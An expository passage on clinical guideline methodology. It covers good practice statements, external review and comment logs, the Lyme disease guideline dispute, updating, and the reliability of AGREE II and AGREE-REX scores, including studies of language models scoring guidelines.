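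The "good practice statement" label is easy to abuse, because a panel without good evidence for a practice it favours can call the practice obvious and skip the rating. Pablo Alonso, a co-author of GRADE's new guidance, says in IR Sant Pau's *New Criteria Established to Distinguish Good Practice Statements and Evidence-Based Recommendations* that some guidelines have included such statements for years without adequate justification. Norris (2024), in *GRADE Good Practice Statements*, asks whether it is time to abandon the category and proposes a new way to classify the advice in guidelines.

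GRADE kept the category but tightened its criteria. The guidance by Dewidar, Akl and colleagues (2026) keeps five screening questions from the original version and requires panels to classify each statement as resting on ethics and human rights, on essential principles and practices, or on established scientific evidence. Panels should also use the relevant rows of the evidence-to-decision table to consider what would happen if clinicians followed the statement. A new reporting tool helps panels document their reasons.

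The warning about bleeding would pass easily on ethical grounds, since patients have a right to know what a drug may do to them. A statement that clinicians should test every patient's blood each month would not pass, because the tests take time and money, false alarms could lead patients to stop a useful drug, and researchers could readily compare monthly tests with less frequent ones. The panel should ask for a review of how often to test and rate the answer.

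The class for established scientific evidence is the most likely loophole. If the evidence is as strong as a panel believes, the panel can usually cite a systematic review and rate the evidence in the ordinary way. Panels that use this class should at least name the research they rely on, so that a reader who doubts the statement can check it.

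## External review, the public record and updating

The tablet panel has agreed on its recommendation, but the doctors who will read it took no part in the discussion. The first standard covers what those doctors can find out about how it was made, the seventh covers who can object before publication, and the eighth covers how the producer keeps the advice current.

### What a producer must make public

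The first standard has a single requirement (1.1), that the producer must give a detailed, publicly accessible account of how it developed and funded the guideline. The Institute of Medicine says readers should learn who wrote the guideline, what clinical experience and interests those people had, who paid, and how the panel weighed evidence, expertise and values.

The committee also wanted the panel to explain the reason for any vagueness. Panels tend to write vaguely when evidence is thin or conflicting, when members cannot agree, or when a topic raises legal, economic or religious difficulties. If the tablet guideline did not say how long treatment should last, a doctor would want to know whether this was because no trial had run beyond a year or because the panel had failed to agree.

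The committee wanted producers to balance public access to deliberations against time, money and members' need to speak frankly, and it did not require open meetings or transcripts. The fifth standard still requires the panel to describe and explain differences of opinion, so readers of the tablet guideline would learn that some members thought the risk of bleeding was too high, but not who those members were.

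Publishing a panel's reasons while keeping its deliberations private is a reasonable compromise, because a junior cardiologist will not readily contradict the head of her department in a published transcript. But outsiders then cannot check whether the published reasons were the ones that decided the matter. A panel could defer to its most senior member and write a respectable rationale afterwards. External review helps because critics can test whether the rationale is sound, whatever happened in the meeting.

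### Who reviews the draft

Under requirement 7.1, reviewers should include a full range of scientific and clinical experts, organisations such as specialty societies, government agencies, patients and the public. The Institute of Medicine suggests including the researchers who ran the key studies or know of relevant ongoing trials, other panels working on the topic, health plans, and drug and device manufacturers. Producers should invite people they expect to disagree. A manufacturer can therefore comment on a draft even though the second standard keeps funders out of the work. This is much safer than giving the company a vote, because the panel can examine a written argument and reject it.

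Different reviewers can catch different mistakes. A trial investigator may spot a misread result, while a hospital manager may point out that the advice requires scanners or staff that most hospitals lack. Societies that helped improve a draft are also often willing to promote the finished guideline.

The guideline producers that the committee looked at organised external review differently. In 2008 the US Preventive Services Task Force sent drafts to federal agencies, primary care organisations and relevant specialties, and asked whether the text was clear, clinically useful and scientifically accurate. In 2009 NICE used a panel of four or five people, including health service managers, industry professionals and a lay person, who commented on the proposed scope as well as the draft. Comments on scope are especially useful because the panel can correct its questions before it starts work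 on answering them.

The committee advised producers to give reviewers clear instructions. Reviewers should focus on whether the evidence is complete, whether the reasoning supports each recommendation and whether each recommendation is feasible. They should back their objections with citations and supply any study they think the panel missed. Qaseem and colleagues want reviewers to examine the methods of the evidence report as well as the clinical content. They also want a summary of the review published with the guideline.

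Under requirement 7.2, reviewers' names stay confidential unless they agree to release them. A young researcher can therefore criticise eminent panel members without risking a job or a grant, but readers cannot tell whether an objection came from a disinterested expert or from someone with money at stake. The seventh standard does not require reviewers to declare their interests, but a producer could publish those interests without naming the reviewers.

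Under requirement 7.4, the producer must also show the draft to the general public, either during external review or immediately afterwards, and give interested people reasonable notice before publishing the final version. The committee conceded that this may look expensive. It can also delay publication, because the panel may have to rewrite recommendations and approve the text again. The committee therefore told producers to allow for an extra meeting in the original timetable.

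### The comment log

Critics can fairly suspect that a panel collected their comments and ignored them. Requirement 7.3 therefore obliges the panel to consider every comment and keep a written record of why it did or did not change the text. The Institute of Medicine suggests a table with each comment, the resulting change and the reason. An entry for the tablet guideline might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Content (invented) |
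|---|---|
| Recommendation | "We suggest adding the tablet to usual care" |
| Reviewer | Number 23, a cardiologist; name withheld; has taken speaking fees from the manufacturer |
| Comment | The panel should write "we recommend", because nearly all my patients do well on the tablet. The draft also omits the attached trial in patients over 80. |
| Response on strength | No change. The recommendation is conditional because informed patients would choose differently, and the reviewer offers no evidence about their choices. |
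| Response on the trial | Text changed. The review team added the trial, in which 30 per 1,000 patients on the tablet had a serious bleed, against 15 per 1,000 on usual care. The guideline now warns that patients over 80 bleed more often. |

The reviewer's fees are a reason to be wary of the request for stronger wording, but they don't affect whether the panel missed a trial.

The panel should judge comments by the same standards of evidence it used to write the draft, so that it doesn't hold its critics to a stricter standard than itself. If it accepted expert opinion as grounds for a recommendation, expert criticism may be enough to change that recommendation. If it required randomised trials, it should not change a recommendation because of forceful opinions or a long list of observational studies.

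The standard requires a written record but does not explicitly require the producer to publish it. The committee called public availability important to transparency and noted that some panels post such material on their websites. The standard ought to require publication, because a private record does little to reassure critics. Publication would also let researchers track how often review changes a draft and whose comments lead to the changes.

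### The Lyme disease investigation

In 2006, the Infectious Diseases Society of America advised against long antibiotic treatment for Lyme disease, partly because it found no convincing biological evidence of infection after standard treatment. A smaller group, the International Lyme and Associated Diseases Society, holds that the infection can persist and may need prolonged treatment. Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, began an antitrust investigation that November, a month after the guideline appeared.

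Johnson and Stricker (2010), in *The Infectious Diseases Society of America Lyme guidelines*, explain the theory for applying antitrust law to this medical dispute, which Johnson helped to devise and present to Blumenthal. When competitors jointly set a standard, the standard replaces competition between them, so the process has to be open and fair. On this view, the specialists were judging rival doctors who sold a different treatment, and insurers were enforcing that judgment.

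Kraemer and Gostin (2009), in *Science, Politics, and Values*, thought the case would have failed. A challenger would have had to show that the society had substantial market power and that the harm to competition outweighed the benefit to patients. They doubted that the society had such power, since insurers and doctors could choose for themselves, and they rejected the second claim because the advice protected patients from a harmful treatment. They also cited a federal court that had upheld an ophthalmology academy's right to label an eye operation experimental. No court ruled on the theory in the Lyme case because the society settled.

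Blumenthal announced his findings in May 2008. The Connecticut Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General's Investigation Reveals Flawed Lyme Disease Guideline Process* (2008), listed these objections among others:

- The society did not check panel members for conflicts of interest before appointing them. Several turned out to have interests in drug companies, diagnostic tests, patents or consulting for insurers.
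- The chair, who already doubted that chronic Lyme disease existed, chose like-minded members without formal approval from the society's oversight committee.
- The society turned away doctors with other views by telling them the panel was full, and later enlarged it.
- An earlier panel, in 2000, removed a member who would not accept its position on chronic Lyme disease.
- The society presented a neurology academy's guideline as independent support, although the two panels shared several members and both chairs.

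The society's defenders had already answered some of these criticisms. A February 2007 article in American Medical News said that the panel had 14 experienced clinicians and scientists from ten leading institutions in three countries, and that its guidelines were rigorously peer reviewed and agreed with those of other major societies. The agreement with the neurologists' guidelines is weaker evidence if the same people wrote both documents. The panel's chair, Gary Wormser, called the financial allegations absurd, saying nobody stood to profit from recommending short courses of generic drugs. Johnson and Stricker reply that panel members could have gained in other ways, since advice that requires laboratory tests benefits holders of test patents and advice against long treatment saves insurers money.

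Kraemer and Gostin note that the published guideline did list potential conflicts of interest, and that nobody had shown they altered its content. They also found that the rival society's guideline panel had included the president of a company that made an alternative Lyme test, and that the society's guideline did not list this conflict.

The society settled without admitting fault, to stop its legal costs from growing. The 2006 guideline stayed in force while a new panel reviewed it. Blumenthal insisted that he had investigated the process and not the science, but he also accused the panel of improperly ignoring evidence for chronic Lyme disease, a charge that is hard to judge without taking a position on the science. CDC, the federal public health agency, continued to direct clinicians to the guideline and pointed out that the agreement identified no inaccuracies in its conclusions.

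### The second panel

The review was far more open than the process that produced the guideline. Blumenthal and the society jointly chose a medical ethicist, Howard Brody, to screen applicants for conflicts of interest. *Final Report of the Lyme Disease Review Panel* (Lantos, Charini and colleagues, 2010) describes 180 days of public input, which brought submissions from about 150 people and organisations. Eighteen people, two of them patients, spoke at an all-day hearing in July 2009. The society broadcast the hearing live and posted the transcripts, slides and testimony. The panel met 16 times, according to Infection Control Today's *Review Panel Upholds Lyme Disease Treatment Guidelines*.

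In April 2010 the panel upheld the whole guideline by eight votes to none. It also supported each recommendation unanimously except one, which passed seven to one. The full report, published online, gives the vote and comments on every recommendation.

The panel's reasoning on long antibiotic treatment for Lyme disease is a good example of applying consistent rules when answering critics. Controlled trials had found little benefit and considerable harm, including blood clots and bloodstream infections from intravenous lines. Supporters of long treatment submitted many case reports and personal accounts of improvement. Lantos and colleagues thought these could suggest hypotheses but not test them, because the reports had no comparison group and some of the patients may never have had Lyme disease.

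The guideline's summary stated that doctors needed laboratory tests to confirm Lyme disease unless the patient had the characteristic rash. Some reviewers objected that the disease is likely in a young patient from coastal New England with facial paralysis, and much less likely in someone whose only symptom is tiredness and who comes from an area where the disease is rare. The panel's vote on whether the statement needed changing was evenly split.

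Under the settlement, a recommendation needed 75% support, or six of eight votes, to survive, so one with only four votes would fail. Johnson and Stricker report that the panel at first treated the tie as a reason to leave the text alone, as if the supermajority were needed to revise the text rather than to keep it. In February 2010 Blumenthal wrote to the society to object. The final report classed the disputed sentence as a summary statement rather than a formal recommendation, so the 75% rule did not apply. Johnson and Stricker regard this as manipulation. The distinction may have been legitimate, but making it after a disputed vote was bound to look bad.

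Johnson and Stricker also objected that the society paid Brody, that most of the reviewers were its members, and that the panel's chair was one of its former presidents. Another objection was that Brody excluded anyone who earned more than $10,000 a year from treating Lyme disease, which removed most of the doctors who favoured long treatment. Johnson and Stricker are parties to the dispute, since both sat on the boards of the rival society and a patient group, and both testified at the hearing. Their objection to society members reviewing their own society's work is still fair, but their objection to the income limit is weaker, because a doctor who earns a living from a disputed treatment has an ordinary financial conflict of interest.

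### Sound advice from a poor process

If Blumenthal's findings were accurate, the society's process had serious faults. Its advice was still well supported, because the trials of long antibiotic treatment did not depend on how the society had picked its panel. The kidney anaemia guideline of the same year gave weakly supported advice, even though its process included public review.

The quality of the process therefore does not prove whether the advice is correct. Process matters mainly because most readers cannot check the advice themselves. A family doctor will not reread the Lyme trials, but can see whether the panel checked for conflicts of interest and answered its critics.

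Kraemer and Gostin feared that the threat of litigation would discourage medical societies from addressing controversial topics. That risk is serious, and a state prosecutor is a poor choice to judge a scientific dispute. A public draft and a comment log would probably not have satisfied the society's fiercest opponents, who rejected even the second panel's work. But they would have let the society show everyone else its written answers without waiting more than three years for a special review to provide them.

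The Infectious Diseases Society of America published its guideline on Lyme disease jointly with the American Academy of Neurology and the American College of Rheumatology (Lantos, Rumbaugh and colleagues, 2020, *Clinical Practice Guidelines by the Infectious Diseases Society of America*). This avoids the earlier problem of panels with shared members citing each other as independent support.

### When advice goes out of date

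The eighth standard covers updating. Under requirement 8.1, the guideline must state when the producer published it, when the review team completed the evidence review, and when the producer proposes to review the guideline again. The date of the evidence review matters because a guideline published this year may rest on a search from three years ago. Under 8.2, the producer must monitor new research regularly, and under 8.3 it must update the guideline when new evidence calls for changing a clinically important recommendation.

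The committee's examples of such evidence were findings that a recommended treatment causes substantial harm, that a new treatment is clearly better, or that a recommendation applies to new groups of patients. Suppose a large trial found that the tablet caused 20 extra serious bleeds per 1,000 patients instead of 5. Those bleeds would cancel out the benefit of the 20 admissions it prevents, even for patients who consider a bleed no worse than an admission, and the panel would have to revise its advice without waiting for the scheduled date.

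Research does not support a single update timetable for every topic. The Institute of Medicine describes a 2001 study in which Shekelle and colleagues assessed 17 guidelines from a federal agency. Seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, three were still valid and the status of one was unclear. The researchers advised reassessing guidelines at least every three years. But when another group updated guidelines on angina and asthma after about three years, it overturned no recommendations and found only one new drug treatment, so a full update would not have been worth the effort.

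A producer can save money by checking whether a guideline needs an update before starting one. Gartlehner and colleagues (2004) compared a limited search for important changes with a full search on six prevention topics. The limited search found fewer studies, but Task Force members judged none of the missed studies important to the decision. The sample was small, but the result supports checking often with limited searches instead of relying on occasional full revisions.

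Parts of the same guideline can also age at different rates. One heart failure guideline had 27 recommendations on diagnosis alone, and the committee could not say how many would have to go out of date before the whole document needed replacing, though a single dangerous one might be enough. NHMRC's *Updating* (2024) says that recommendations may need different review dates. It also reports that producers often know an update is due but have to wait for funding, and tells them to document the need anyway. A public warning costs little and protects readers from relying on advice the producer no longer trusts.

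The producer of a living guideline keeps searching for evidence and revises individual recommendations as results appear, instead of reopening the whole document every few years. Readers then need to know which version was in force on a given day, particularly if a court later asks whether a doctor followed it. *The Living Guidelines Handbook* covers version control, dropping questions that are no longer a priority, and taking a guideline out of living mode. Frequent revision is harder to reconcile with the seventh standard, because a long public consultation on each change would cancel much of the gain in speed. A producer could reasonably reserve full consultation for changes that reverse a recommendation or alter its strength.

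### Disclosing the use of AI

Guideline producers can now use AI for parts of this work, such as searching for studies and extracting their results. In January 2025 the Guidelines International Network published eight principles for using AI in guideline work: transparency, preplanning, additionality (the tool should add something of value), credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. A working group based them on a literature review and practical examples. The principles apply to every stage of a guideline, from planning to appraisal, but do not include instructions for particular tools.

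The Network expects panels to report their use of AI in a structured way, involve people with expertise in AI and set aside money for using it properly. Such reporting extends the first standard's disclosure of methods to software. If the tablet panel's reviewers had used a language model to discard irrelevant studies, a useful report would include the model's name and version, its instructions, and the number of discarded studies that a person had checked. Otherwise, a reader could not tell whether the reviewers had judged the missing trial in patients over 80 irrelevant or the software had dropped it without anyone noticing.

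## AGREE II: how a guideline is scored and how reliable the score is

A doctor choosing between the tablet guideline and a rival could compare their panels, conflicts of interest, evidence tables and comment logs, but few doctors have the time. An appraisal instrument such as AGREE II (Appraisal of Guidelines, Research and Evaluation) lets someone else score the guidelines. A 2013 review found 40 such instruments, according to *Guideline appraisal with AGREE II* (Hoffmann-Eßer, Siering and colleagues, 2017).

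### From four points to seven

An international group of guideline producers and researchers released the first AGREE instrument in 2003. They had 194 appraisers score 100 guidelines from 11 countries, revised the questions, and then had 70 new appraisers test the revised version on three guidelines per country. The final version had 23 items in six domains, each item scored on a four-point scale. *Development and validation of an international appraisal instrument for assessing the quality* (2003) reports that 95% of the appraisers found the instrument useful.

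Some of the same researchers later identified problems with the first AGREE instrument. *AGREE II* (Brouwers, Kho and colleagues, 2010) explains that the original four-point scale did not meet accepted standards for designing a measurement, which put the instrument's reliability at risk. Nobody had systematically asked different kinds of user whether the items were useful, or established that the scores reflected differences in guideline quality. After two studies of these questions, the researchers released AGREE II with a seven-point scale. They had also hoped to offer shorter versions for particular users, but clinicians, policymakers and guideline producers all rated the items as very useful, so there was no evidence for cutting any.

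The revision changed about half of the items, mostly in wording. In 2003 appraisers checked only whether the guideline recorded conflicts of interest, whereas AGREE II appraisers also check whether the panel addressed them. The researchers added an item on the strengths and limitations of the evidence and dropped a separate item on trying out the guideline with its users. AGREE, the organisation that maintains the instrument, has since updated the manual but not the core content.

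| Domain | Items | What appraisers rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | Specific descriptions of the objectives, the health questions, and the people to whom the guideline applies |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | All relevant professions on the panel; the views of patients or the public sought; target users clearly defined |
| Rigour of development | 8 | Systematic search; criteria for selecting evidence; strengths and limitations of the evidence; method of forming recommendations; benefits, side effects and risks considered; explicit link from evidence to recommendations; external expert review; procedure for updating |
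| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Specific, unambiguous recommendations; clear presentation of the different options; key recommendations easy to find |
| Applicability | 4 | Barriers and facilitators; advice or tools for putting the recommendations into practice; resource implications; criteria for monitoring or audit |
| Editorial independence | 2 | Content not influenced by the funder's views; members' competing interests recorded and addressed |

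A rating of 1 means the guideline contains no information on the item or reports it very poorly. A 7 means the reporting is exceptional and meets every criterion in the manual.

These items overlap considerably with the Institute of Medicine's standards but are less strict about conflicts of interest. No item addresses the chair's independence or limits how many panel members may have conflicts. A guideline might therefore score fairly well even if nearly everyone on its panel consulted for the manufacturer, provided the panel recorded those ties and described how it handled them.

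### Calculating a domain score

Each domain gets its own percentage. Appraisers add up their ratings for the domain and apply this formula, as given in *An exploration of how developers use qualitative evidence*:

*Domain score = (obtained total − minimum possible total) ÷ (maximum possible total − minimum possible total) × 100%*

Suppose four appraisers rate the tablet guideline on rigour of development. The domain has eight items, so the lowest possible total is 4 × 8 × 1 = 32 and the highest is 4 × 8 × 7 = 224. If the ratings add up to 142, the score is (142 − 32) ÷ (224 − 32) = 110 ÷ 192, or 57%.

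A score of 57% means that the average rating was about 4.4 out of 7, not that the guideline met 57% of the requirements. Different patterns of ratings can produce the same score. A guideline with perfect ratings on six of the eight items, but no external review and no procedure for updating, would score 75% for rigour. A guideline with ratings of 5 or 6 throughout could get the same score. A reader who cares about external review has to look at the rating for that item.

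One person's opinion affects scores much more in domains with few items. With two appraisers, totals for editorial independence can run from 4 to 28, a range of 24 points. If one appraiser raises one rating from 3 to 6, the domain score rises by 3 ÷ 24, or 12.5 percentage points. The same change raises the rigour score by only about 3 percentage points, because the range for that domain is 96 points. Four appraisers would halve these effects, but with two, a 12-point difference in editorial independence between two guidelines may reflect only how one person read one sentence about funding.

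Items that do not apply to a guideline are also difficult to score. AGREE suggests either skipping such an item and adjusting the formula or giving it a 1 and explaining why. It discourages skipping items and recommends choosing an approach in advance. The choice can change the score considerably. For example, if a guideline has no use for audit criteria and every appraiser gives the other three applicability items a 5, its applicability score is 50% with a 1 for the audit item and 67% without that item.

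The problem is worse when people score documents that are not clinical guidelines. AGREE allows this, but warns that documents produced by other methods tend to score badly, especially on rigour. *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists* used AGREE II to score checklists for reporting medical AI research. CONSORT-AI, a checklist for clinical trials, scored 97% for rigour and 100% in every other domain, while MINIMAR scored 18% for rigour. A reporting checklist does not recommend any treatment, so the appraisers must have interpreted the item on benefits, side effects and risks loosely. Their scores may rank the checklists against each other, but are hard to compare with scores for clinical guidelines.

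### Two overall judgements and no pass mark

After rating the 23 items, each appraiser rates the guideline's overall quality from 1 to 7 and decides whether to recommend it for use, answering "yes", "yes, with modifications" or "no". Appraisers should consider the domain scores when making these two judgements but should not calculate the answers from them.

AGREE also advises against combining the six domains into one score and sets no cut-off between good and poor guidelines, because people use the instrument for different purposes and so care about different domains. A hospital that wants to adopt a guideline soon may need a high applicability score, while a researcher looking for a sound evidence review can ignore that domain. This is sensible, but it leaves users without a rule for acting on the six percentages and two judgements they get.

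Many users therefore make up their own rules. Even a Canadian registry of research methods, in NCCMT's *Appraisal of Guidelines for Research & Evaluation (AGREE) II Instrument*, describes an overall score that users get by summing the domains. Researchers also set their own cut-offs:

- *An Evaluation of Web-Based Clinical Practice Guidelines for Managing Problems*, on cannabis use, counted domain scores of at least 65% as moderate to high quality, because guidelines approved by Australia's national health research council typically score above that.
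- *The long-term risk of cardiovascular disease among women* called scores below 30% low, those from 30% to 70% moderate, and those above 70% high.
- Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, required at least 60% in every domain except applicability.

The tablet guideline's 57% for rigour would fail the first and third rules and count as moderate under the second. The choice of cut-off can also change how many guidelines in a field count as high quality. Mao and colleagues examined 227 rehabilitation guidelines and found that 32 were high quality with a cut-off of 60%, and 68 with a cut-off of 50%. The label "high quality according to AGREE II" therefore means little unless the reader knows which rule was used.

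Hoffmann-Eßer and colleagues studied how appraisers handle the two overall judgements. They found 118 publications, covering 1,453 guidelines, that reported all six domain scores. Of these publications, 77% gave results for at least one overall judgement but only 32% for both. In ten of the 70 publications that rated overall quality, the rating was apparently just an average of the domain scores, which AGREE II does not allow.

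The researchers then left out those ten and used the rest to estimate how much each domain mattered. Rigour had the strongest association with overall quality (coefficient 0.30), followed by clarity (0.20), scope (0.18), applicability (0.16), and editorial independence and stakeholder involvement (about 0.06 each). The pattern for recommending a guideline was similar. Ten extra points for rigour nearly tripled the odds of a "yes" rather than a "no", while ten extra points for editorial independence made no detectable difference.

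Appraisers therefore seem to give conflicts of interest and the makeup of the panel very little weight in their verdicts, although the Institute of Medicine devotes a standard to each. The analysis may understate this weight somewhat, because the domain scores are correlated and the model cannot fully separate their effects. But anyone worried about a sponsor's influence, as critics of the kidney anaemia guideline were, should check the editorial independence score rather than rely on the appraisers' recommendation.

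### Do appraisers agree with each other?

One of two measures of the instrument's reliability is internal consistency, which shows how closely the ratings of items within a domain vary together. It is usually measured by Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1. Alpha ranged from 0.64 to 0.88 across the domains of the 2003 instrument, and the cannabis researchers cite almost the same range for AGREE II, 0.64 to 0.89. These values are acceptable, and a very high alpha would not necessarily be better, because if two items always get the same rating as each other, the second adds no information.

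The second figure measures agreement between appraisers, usually as an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement, and a value near 0 means the ratings barely reflect real differences between guidelines. The cannabis researchers cite agreement of 0.63 to 0.84 across the domains with four appraisers. *Recommendations for Diagnosis and Treatment of Lumbosacral Radicular Pain* cites an earlier study, also with four appraisers, in which agreement on single items ranged from 0.66 to 0.93.

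Less experienced or less coordinated teams can do far worse. The four appraisers in Mao and colleagues' study trained with the official manual and tutorial, scored some guidelines as a pilot and discussed their differences. In their first formal round, agreement still ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 across domains. It was lowest for clarity of presentation, where they agreed less than they would have by chance. A consensus meeting raised the range to 0.43 to 0.81.

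The team then wrote a workbook that reduced the seven-point scale to three levels of performance (high, low and very low) and gave examples for each item. When they scored with the workbook, agreement rose to between 0.84 and 0.93. Part of the gain may have come from practice and discussion, since the same people were scoring again and there was no comparison group without the workbook. Mao and colleagues also used their own modified version of the ICC, so their figures are not strictly comparable with those from other studies. Still, agreement stayed high when the team later added new guidelines.

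The workbook addresses a known weakness of the seven-point scale. *A Systematic Critical Appraisal of Clinical Practice Guidelines in Juvenile Idiopathic Arthritis* argues that only 1 and 7 are well defined and that little distinguishes a 3 from a 4 or a 5. The move from four points to seven gave appraisers more room to record small differences in quality, but also more room to give different scores without disagreeing about anything specific.

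AGREE recommends at least two appraisers per guideline, preferably four, but doesn't require a minimum level of agreement between them. Researchers also describe the same level of agreement differently. An ICC of 0.70 is "good" on the scale that Mao and colleagues use, but moderate in the study of qualitative evidence, where the top category is for figures above 0.75. Appraisers may also settle their differences by discussion and report one agreed set of ratings. Readers then cannot see how far apart the appraisers were at the start unless the report also gives the original ratings.

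Using more appraisers also takes more time. Brouwers and colleagues estimated an average of 1.5 hours per appraiser for each guideline, or six hours for a full team of four. At that rate, a team of four would need more than 1,300 hours in total to score Mao and colleagues' 227 guidelines. Two experts in that study worked much faster when they scored six guidelines on knee ligament surgery, averaging 15 and seven minutes per guideline. The slower expert's ratings were closer to other researchers' published scores, with an ICC of 0.73 compared with 0.65.

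### Do the scores reflect quality?

Agreement between appraisers doesn't show that AGREE II measures guideline quality. To test whether it does, its creators gave people guideline content that they had designed to be of high or low quality. *Appraisal of clinical practice guidelines for management of paediatric type 2 diabetes* reports that the scores differed significantly between the two. The companion paper on validity, by Brouwers, Kho and colleagues (2010), reports that participants found the new manual helpful for distinguishing between guidelines of varying quality.

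This test shows that appraisers respond to the features the instrument is supposed to measure. The test is fairly easy to pass, because the researchers who decided what good content looks like had also worked on the items. The main AGREE II paper has 13 authors, three of whom declared that they were trustees of the AGREE Research Trust, which manages the instrument. They have no obvious financial stake in the result, but tests by other researchers deserve particular attention.

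The 2003 field test provides some evidence from real guidelines that the scores reflect quality. Guidelines from established programmes scored higher on editorial independence, and those issued after a country had adopted a national policy scored higher on rigour. However, guidelines with separate technical documentation also scored higher on rigour. Careful producers may write more documentation, but the appraisers may also have rewarded the documentation itself.

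### High scores and doubtful advice

The main objection to AGREE II is that appraisers score the process and the reporting, so a well-documented guideline can score highly and still give bad advice. Suppose the tablet panel searched the literature thoroughly, tabulated the admissions and bleeds, and sent the draft for external review, but then strongly recommended the tablet to everyone with the heart condition. For patients with the milder form, the tablet causes one serious bleed for every admission it prevents, so the advice is wrong for them. The appraisers could still fairly rate the guideline highly for the search, the consideration of harms, the link to the evidence and the clarity of the wording. No item covers whether the strength of a recommendation fits the evidence, so an appraiser who noticed the mistake could object only in the overall judgements.

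Nuckols and colleagues found that five guidelines on muscle and joint disorders scored well on technical quality, some above 80% for rigour, but the clinicians who examined them reported that they left out common clinical situations and contained recommendations of uncertain validity. *Development and Validation of a Tool to Assess the Quality* (Brouwers, Spithoff and colleagues, 2020) cites this study and similar results for guidelines on disability as a reason for creating a second instrument.

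Eikermann, Holzmann and colleagues (2014), in *Tools for assessing the content of guidelines are needed*, examined AGREE II and four other instruments for judging guidelines or evidence reviews. They concluded that none of the five allowed a full assessment of content and that most of their questions concerned documentation. For example, AGREE II appraisers check whether a guideline defines its medical terms, but not whether the definitions are sensible. They are supposed to judge whether the search strategy was appropriate, but AGREE II gives them no procedure for doing so. They also rate the guideline as a whole, so one dangerous recommendation among 40 good ones may barely affect the score.

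Conversely, a user who rejected every guideline with a low score for editorial independence might have rejected the sound advice in the 2006 Lyme disease guideline.

Brouwers and colleagues conceded, as the creators of the first instrument had, that a high score does not guarantee sound advice. This limitation would be hard to remove, because appraisers could score the advice itself only if they already knew the right answer, in which case they would not need the guideline. Two expert appraisers might also disagree about the tablet for the same reasons that divided the panel.

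Good reporting also makes faults easier to find. A reader of the imaginary tablet guideline could work out from the table of results that patients with milder disease gain nothing, and ignore the recommendation for them. The reader could not do this if the panel had published only its conclusion. The scores therefore still have some value despite the objection, but a high score is a reason to read a guideline closely and a poor reason to follow it without reading it.

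### AGREE-REX and the quality of recommendations

The second instrument, AGREE-REX (the last part stands for Recommendations Excellence), is supposed to fill part of this gap. Appraisers use it alongside AGREE II to judge whether the recommendations are credible and whether people could carry them out. They can apply it to one recommendation or to a group. It has nine items, each rated from 1 to 7:

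- Clinical applicability: the evidence, relevance to the clinicians who will use the advice, and relevance to patients.
- Values and preferences: those of the guideline's users, patients, policymakers and the panel itself.
- Implementability: the purpose of the recommendations, and how to adapt and adopt them locally.

Appraisers using AGREE-REX could assess the recommendation about the tablet more fully. Two of the tool's criteria are whether the strength of a recommendation matches the trade-off between benefits and harms, and whether the guideline explains how to tailor its advice to different groups of patients. The panel's blanket recommendation would score poorly on both.

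Brouwers, Spithoff and colleagues tested a draft of AGREE-REX by having 322 guideline users, researchers and producers score 161 guidelines, with two people for each. Two members of the research team separately scored all 161 with AGREE II. The overall AGREE-REX score had low correlations with the AGREE II domains, including 0.27 for rigour, 0.10 for clarity and 0.43 for applicability, the highest. This supports the objection that AGREE II scores reveal little about the quality of a guideline's recommendations, at least as these participants judged it.

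The overall AGREE-REX score correlated much more strongly with participants' general ratings of whether the recommendations were clinically credible (0.76) and implementable (0.81). Brouwers and colleagues treat this as evidence of validity. That evidence is weaker than it looks because the same people gave both sets of ratings in the same exercise, and anyone who liked a guideline would probably have rated it higher on both. Alpha was 0.94 for the draft's 11 items, which also suggests a general impression may have influenced every answer.

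Agreement between participants was poor. The estimated reliability of the average score was 0.47 with two appraisers, 0.57 with three, 0.64 with four and 0.69 with five. The researchers calculated these figures with the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability improves as more people's scores are averaged. By the same formula, reaching 0.80 would take about nine appraisers. The participants had worked alone, without formal training, and a coordinated team can do much better. In *Rigorous Assessment of Guidelines on COVID-19-Related Thrombotic or Thromboembolic Disease*, four appraisers reached 0.85 with AGREE-REX and 0.87 with AGREE II. Reliability therefore depends on the team as well as the instrument, so one team's published figures do not show that another team's scores are reliable.

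Participants used one scale in the draft to rate how well a guideline documented each topic, such as patients' values, and a second to rate how far the panel had considered that topic when forming the recommendations. The two sets of ratings correlated at more than 0.90, and most participants disliked having both scales or could not tell them apart. People who have only the published text can't tell whether what a panel wrote about patients' values changed anyone's mind. The researchers merged the two scales into one.

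AGREE-REX therefore only partly closes the gap. Its items cover the right subjects, but appraisers still judge them mainly by what the guideline reports. The researchers also cut the instrument from 11 items to nine after the test and could not afford to repeat the study on the final version. Appraisers' backgrounds may also affect the scores. *Assessment of the quality of recommendations from 161 clinical practice guidelines* (Florez, Brouwers and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in the same exercise, people with no experience of AGREE II gave higher scores than those who had used it.

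Users have begun to invent cut-offs for this instrument too. The study of women's cardiovascular risk counted scores below 30% as low, while *Nutritional care in rehabilitation and acute care of stroke patients* set the cut-off at 40%.

### Language models as appraisers

Scoring is slow, and much of the work is finding statements in a long document, so researchers have tried using language models for it. In *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o score 28 guidelines on monitoring drug levels in patients. The model scored each guideline four times and took about three minutes on average. Its agreement with published human scores was 0.75, which is within the range for human teams.

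GPT-4o's domain scores were on average 12.5 percentage points higher than the human ones, and 95% of individual differences were expected to fall between 31 points lower and 56 points higher. The model matched people almost exactly on clarity but overrated stakeholder involvement by 22 points. A guideline that people scored at 50% would typically get about 62% from the model, enough to pass a 60% cut-off. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Altammami, Ares-Rufo and colleagues, 2026) describes another study in which a model's scores were 22 to 60 points higher than people's, depending on the domain.

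Mao and colleagues tested whether their workbook would help models as it had helped people. Their programs, built around DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini, looked up the relevant scoring criteria before rating each item. They rated 221 of the rehabilitation guidelines, once with AGREE II alone and once with the workbook added.

| Appraisers compared | AGREE II alone | With the workbook |
|---|---|---|
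| DeepSeek-R1 and human experts | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| o1-mini and human experts | 0.63 | 0.69 |

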